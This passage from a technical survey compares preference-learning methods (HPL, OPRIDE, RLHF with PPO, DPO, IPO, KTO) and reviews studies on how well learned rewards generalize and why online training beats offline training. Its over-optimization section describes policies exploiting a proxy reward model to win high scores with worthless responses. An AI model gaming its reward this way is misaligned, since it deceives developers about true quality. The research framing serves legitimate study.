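In the gambling example described earlier, the risky action occurs five times in the compared clips and leads to the good state in three of them. Suppose the fitted reward is +1 for the risky action with the good outcome, −1 for the risky action with the bad outcome, and 0 for the safe action. The risky action then averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 over the compared clips, which is higher than the safe action's 0. In the unlabeled data, the good outcome follows the risky action only 10% of the time, so the average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Gao and colleagues fitted both kinds of model 500 times in this example. All the models predicted every preference correctly, but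 the ordinary models overrated the risky action in almost half of the runs, while HPL consistently scored the safe action higher.

The larger experiments used IQL and human comparisons. "Cloned" data come partly from a policy that imitates human demonstrations. The imitation column refers to copying only the chosen clips.

| Data | Imitation | Plain reward model | Transformer | IPL | HPL | True rewards |
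|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and walker, average of four datasets | 9.2 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 90.0 | 99.7 |
| Pen turning, human demonstrations | 36.4 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
| Pen turning, cloned data | 31.1 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 83.4 |

On the pen tasks, copying the chosen clips worked better than labeling the large dataset with an ordinary reward model. Adding unlabeled data can therefore hurt performance if the reward model labels it badly. HPL did much better on the human demonstrations, although its five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23. On the cloned data it barely beat imitation. The two hammering datasets are of little use for comparing methods, since even true rewards led to scores below 2.

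Implementation choices also matter when judging HPL's lead. On the hopper's medium-replay data, an earlier paper reported a score of 11.6 for the plain reward model, but Gao and colleagues' own version scored 64.3, about 53 points higher. HPL scored 83.0. Gao and colleagues note that choices such as how to normalize the rewards can have a significant effect. The same issue complicates the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

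Gao and colleagues also took the comparisons and the unlabeled recordings from policies of different quality, for example comparisons from medium-expert data and recordings from medium data. HPL did better than the other methods in most of these combinations. It still outperformed the plain reward model when they cut the unlabeled data to a tenth. Both methods improved with more comparisons. Looking further into the future helped HPL only up to a point, probably because long stretches of behavior are hard to compress accurately.

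### Which recorded clips to compare

If the annotator hasn't started yet, the laboratory can choose which of its 1,000 clips she compares. *OPRIDE* picks pairs for which her answer would say most about the best policy. It trains several reward functions on resampled versions of the existing comparisons, then uses IQL to train a value function V for each. From these it looks for two value functions i and j and two clips A and B that maximize

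|(Vᵢ(A) − Vⱼ(A)) − (Vᵢ(B) − Vⱼ(B))|.

Suppose one value function gives clips A, B and C the values 10, 8 and 3, and another gives them 4, 2 and 7. The functions differ by 6 on both A and B, but both place A ahead of B by 2 points, so the annotator's answer about that pair would not help choose between them. For A and C, the first function puts A ahead by 7 and the second puts C ahead by 3, so the criterion is 7 + 3 = 10 and her answer would count strongly against one of them. The reward and value functions are retrained after each answer.

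Earlier methods often choose clips on which the reward functions disagree, which may use comparisons on movements that no good policy would make. Values depend on where a movement leads, so disagreement between them is more relevant to which policy is best. The theoretical analysis links the number of comparisons needed to the complexity of the possible best value functions. According to the paper, this should in many cases be much lower than the complexity of the possible reward functions.

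The paper reports strong results on Meta-World with as few as ten comparisons, and better results than earlier methods on locomotion, manipulation and navigation tasks. Ten comparisons would give binary labels to only 20 clips, so choosing comparisons well helps mainly if a reward model then generalizes from those labels to other clips.

The laboratory could also use a cheaper annotator to label more clips. Gemini could judge the 900 remaining clips in pairs in less than half an hour at the speed it reached in the experiments of Luu and colleagues. Every recorded step would then have a binary label, though some labels would reflect Gemini's mistakes.

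## Evidence from language models, which produce unrecorded responses

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Researchers often simplify this by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, as Song, Swamy and colleagues do in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). A preference dataset then contains two responses to each prompt and a judgment of which is better.

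Almost every response a model writes is unrecorded. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens, and the dataset contains two of them per prompt. But a developer, unlike the robot laboratory, can produce new responses safely and cheaply. Each action has the known effect of adding a token to the text, so no one needs to learn a model of the environment. Only human verdicts are scarce. Whether reward modeling is worthwhile here depends on how well a reward learned from recorded pairs generalizes to new responses.

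### Which methods score new responses

In the standard form of RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the recorded pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. It is usually a language model whose last layer returns a single number instead of token probabilities. PPO then samples new responses from the policy and adjusts the policy to maximize

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y a response, r̂ the reward model and π_ref the *reference model*, usually the language model as it was before this training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the new policy writes. If training has made a response 100 times as probable as before and β is 0.1, the response loses 0.1 · log 100 = 0.46 of its reward. Like the pessimism of offline algorithms, this penalty keeps the policy near familiar behavior.

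Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged. It samples n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Binary labels can't support either method, because a new response has no label.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids scoring new responses. Its derivation starts from the policy that maximizes the objective above,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

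where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only their difference. The remaining term, β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), is the *implicit reward*. DPO trains the policy directly by minimizing

−log σ(β · log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))),

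where σ is the sigmoid, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. Their implicit rewards are then +0.07 and −0.07, and the predicted probability of the verdict is only 0.53. To predict the verdict with a probability of 0.9, the policy must raise the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of 3.5 billion. If both responses have 100 tokens, it can do this by making each token of the chosen response only about 12% more probable and each token of the rejected response about 10% less probable.

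### How close these methods come to reward labeling

DPO computes its loss only on recorded responses and needs no separate reward model, which Xu and colleagues count as an advantage of binary labeling. Like binary labels with no upper limit, DPO has the weakness that no finite gap between the two responses best fits a single verdict.

A variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) removes that problem by giving every pair the same target gap and penalizing the squared distance from it. This comes closer to binary labeling, which also gives all pairs of equally long clips the same gap. (Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, print the target as β/2 and also write that a larger β means stronger regularization. A target of 1/(2β) would fit that statement, but β/2 does not.)

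The implicit reward in DPO and IPO is a function that returns a number for any response, recorded or not, rather than a list of labels. Training on recorded responses also changes the probabilities of all other responses, because one network produces all the probabilities and they must add up to 1.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs of responses, only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable. A binary label gives the same information about a clip. KTO trains the policy directly on its labels, while binary labeling passes its labels to a separate reinforcement learning algorithm as rewards.

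| Method | Responses it uses | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | New ones, sampled throughout training | A reward model |
| Best-of-n | n new ones per prompt | A reward model |
| DPO and IPO | Recorded pairs | Implicit in the policy's probabilities |
| KTO | Recorded single responses | Implicit, fitted to desirable and undesirable labels |

### Over-optimization

A reward model that is right about most responses can still lead to bad ones if a policy or a selection procedure searches hard enough for high scores. Suppose 1% of the responses to a prompt are worthless but receive the top score from the reward model. The others have true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model ranks them correctly. A single random response has an expected quality of 0.50. Selecting the highest-scoring of 10 responses raises the expected quality to 0.82, because the 10 usually include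 a good response and include a worthless one only 10% of the time. Selecting from 100 lowers it to 0.36, because the 100 include a worthless response 63% of the time, and the procedure then always selects one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure true quality. As optimization continued, true quality first rose and then fell.

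Tang and colleagues used a similar design to compare online and offline training. Their gold model had 11 billion parameters, and the proxy and the policy had 770 million each. In the offline runs, they trained the policy with IPO on recorded pairs that the gold model had labeled. The online runs used the same loss on new pairs that the current policy generated and the proxy labeled. They had trained the proxy on the same recorded pairs, so neither method had access to more gold labels than the other. In both the offline and online runs, on all four datasets, the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

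The online runs declined because the proxy became less accurate during training as the policy's responses became less like those in the dataset. The offline runs had no reward model to exploit but declined too, so leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization.

One reason is that DPO and IPO, like contrastive preference learning, constrain only the ratio between the probabilities of recorded responses. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2, and an annotator prefers A to B. A new policy could give A 0.792, B 0.008 and C 0.2, or it could give A 0.198, B 0.002 and C 0.8. Both policies make A 99 times as probable as B, so they have the same DPO loss, although the second mostly produces C, which nobody has judged. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the probability of the winning recorded responses fell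 during training, most of all in the offline runs.

### Ranking responses from new sources

One can test how well learned rewards extrapolate by having them rank pairs of responses that differ from the training data and counting how often their rankings match the preference labels. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested explicit reward models and DPO's implicit rewards this way, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The figures below are percentages of correct rankings, averaged over the three models.

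| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| Average | 76.6 | 76.7 | 66.3 | 63.5 |

On familiar data, the two kinds of reward did equally well. On other datasets, the explicit models averaged 1 to 5 points higher in all nine combinations of language model and training data. But both kinds lost at least 10 points on average, so the change of dataset mattered more than the kind of reward.

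Some of that loss comes from noisier preference labels in some datasets, not from a failure to extrapolate. The detailed results for the smallest model allow a fairer comparison, on the same test pairs. On pairs from HH-RLHF, an explicit model trained on that dataset scored 70%, while one trained on UltraFeedback scored 58%. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a model trained on that dataset and one trained on UltraFeedback both scored 74%. How far a reward model can extrapolate evidently depends on both the data it was trained on and the data it is applied to.

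A second test used the rewards to choose training data. A model with 2 billion parameters, already trained with ordinary DPO, generated eight responses to each new prompt. The responses with the highest and lowest learned rewards formed a new pair for further training. On a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, DPO alone had a win rate of 10.1%. Two rounds of further training raised this to 13.9% with an explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

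### Rewording and changes of subject

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, distinguish new responses that reword familiar ones from those on a different subject. They trained rewards on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For one set of tests, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in a chat dataset or translate them into French or Spanish. The table again gives the percentage of correct rankings.

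| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit rewards did far better with new wording. Implicit rewards did better, by about 10 points, when the subject changed from chat to math and code. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes weaker generalization as a tradeoff for DPO's simplicity, but in these results, which kind of reward generalized better depended on what changed. In the last row, neither kind did noticeably better than chance, even though both had ranked 97% of new math pairs correctly.

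The evidence that implicit rewards do better on other subjects is mixed. Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, the chat dataset in the table, and tested their smallest model on the reasoning tasks of a benchmark that Razin and colleagues also used. On those tasks, the explicit reward scored 83% and the implicit reward 72%. The two studies also disagree on familiar data, where implicit rewards trailed by 11 points in one study and by 2 in the other. The studies used different language models, and Lin and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each kind of reward. Either difference may explain the disagreement.

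The sensitivity to wording has a clearer explanation. An explicit model turns each response into a vector h, which tends to reflect its meaning, and multiplies this vector by a set of weights. If only those weights change, one training step on a pair changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose "Yes" has the vector (1, 0), "No" has (0, 1) and "Sure" has (0.9, 0.2). Training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" then raises the reward of "Sure" in proportion to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, although "Sure" was not in the data.

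An implicit reward depends on the specific tokens in a response, because a language model's output layer has a separate row of weights for each token. If each response is a single token and only this layer changes, training on a preference between "Yes" and "No" adjusts the rows for those two tokens and leaves the rows for "Sure" and "Never" unchanged. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" therefore stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen tokens remains exactly 50% under these conditions. In this simplified case, an implicit reward model can rank the responses it was trained on when they follow new prompts, but it can't rank new responses any better than a list of labels could.

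With longer responses, implicit rewards can do worse than guessing. The team wrote four phrases that express agreement and four that express disagreement, then trained models to prefer agreement, this time updating all layers. Both kinds of reward ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit rewards still always ranked agreement higher, but implicit rewards did so only 2% of the time. The analysis suggests that this happens because raising the probability of one wording can take probability away from another that would have fitted in the same place.

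### Fresh responses against recorded ones

Ranking accuracy is only indirectly related to how well the trained policy writes. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, online training had a higher win rate than offline training at nearly every distance from the starting model, and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpful answers than for the other two tasks. Yet the offline policies ranked the recorded pairs more accurately than the online ones. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate.

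*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for online training when every run used DPO as the loss. The models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. In online training, the current model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the current model on the top and bottom ones. The reward model started from the same language model as offline DPO and learned from the same human preferences. Online training had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, both with the full set of human preferences and with only part of it.

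The online and offline runs took the same number of steps, so extra training doesn't explain online training's lead. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the recorded pairs did.

One of their experiments separates the effect of the reward model's labels from the effect of new responses. The researchers built a dataset only from summaries that the starting model wrote, and GPT-4o chose the preferred ones. They trained a reward model on these choices, used it to label summaries from the same starting model, and ran DPO on the result. The policy was about as good as one trained directly on GPT-4o's choices, so relabeling the starting model's summaries did not help. But when the reward model scored summaries from the policy that DPO had already improved, further training raised the win rate again.

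Accurate labels on good responses don't guarantee improvement either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs with their best online policies and labeled them with the gold model, so the labels were correct by the experiment's standard. Offline training on this dataset improved the starting model only slightly. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. So how much a reward label helps a language model depends partly on whether the labeled response resembles what the policy would currently write.

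### Competing explanations for the gap

The benefit of a reward model is surprising because the model is trained on the recorded verdicts and can't contain more information about people's preferences than those verdicts do. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the best fit in each case. The observed gap must therefore come from a condition that fails in practice.

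Song and colleagues investigate coverage as a possible cause. They prove that DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only if the reference model gives a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might write. For RLHF, it is enough for this to hold for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. The stronger condition is very hard to meet. For example, if the reference model gives each token of a 50-token response a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that response is about 10¹⁵ times as likely to write it as the reference model is.

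RLHF needs less coverage because it measures the KL divergence on responses from the new policy. In the example with A, B and C, the divergence is 0.51 for the policy that mostly writes A and 0.96 for the one that mostly writes C, so the KL penalty distinguishes two policies that have the same DPO loss. Song and colleagues therefore add this penalty to DPO and estimate it from fresh responses that nobody has scored. Their method, HyPO, did better than DPO on summaries and general chat, so some of the benefit of fresh responses doesn't depend on giving them rewards.

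Coverage probably isn't the whole explanation. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier results in which adding the penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap. Tang and colleagues saved every response pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on these pairs in random order. On most datasets, this worked little better than ordinary offline training, even though the new policy was trained on the same responses as the online policy.

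That experiment suggests that the cause is optimization instead, since only the order of the examples differed. In an online run, each pair comes from the current policy, so training shifts probability between responses that the policy might write. After shuffling, many pairs come from much earlier or later versions of the policy. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses need not come from exactly the current policy. Swamy and colleagues tested a related idea, that more examples make the best policy easier to find even if they add no information. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate barely improved.

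Their explanation is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. A reward model can judge routes through a maze by learning only that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction at every junction. If a network learns simple rules from fewer examples, the reward model can learn the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal under it. Offline training searches among all policies, including many that aren't optimal under any simple rule.

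If this is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. With two-word summaries, online training added about one point at most. It added nothing when summaries were scored by how many words they shared, in order, with a human-written reference summary, since judging then requires knowing the reference.

Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the recorded pairs cover them better, and the coverage argument also implies a small gap. In the other task, a reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

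Swamy and colleagues also applied this explanation to the lower accuracy of implicit rewards, arguing that an implicit reward model is a policy and so has to learn the harder task. Razin and colleagues reject this argument. They prove that an implicit reward model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this factor is 7.4, so a model that wrote a correct response once in a trillion attempts would still almost never write one.

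They confirmed this with a graph puzzle in which the answer is a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a closed route that visits every point exactly once. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. After training, implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and explicit rewards 98.0%, yet the implicit model's policy produced no correct routes. Easier judging may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but it doesn't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. Their dependence on specific tokens is a better supported explanation.

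### The case for offline methods

RLHF has to sample responses throughout training and score each with a reward model that is often a large language model itself. DPO does neither, so it may be worth using even if its win rate is somewhat lower. Careful tuning can also reduce the gap. Swamy and colleagues report that their offline DPO scored significantly higher than in earlier work because they spent a long time tuning its settings. Older comparisons with a poorly tuned DPO may therefore overstate the advantage of RLHF.

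The advantage of online training also varies by task. On the Chatbot Arena data, Tang and colleagues found that imitating the winning recorded responses did about as well as the online version of the same method, and slightly better when the policy could move far from its starting point. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether it would close at larger sizes. Today's leading models are much larger than any in these experiments.

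Tang and colleagues don't conclude that offline methods must do worse. If developers regularly replace the recorded pairs with new ones from the current model, an offline algorithm becomes an online one with effectively no change to its form. For language models, this requires computing time and either new verdicts or a reward model that can supply them, while the robot laboratory would have to run its arm again.
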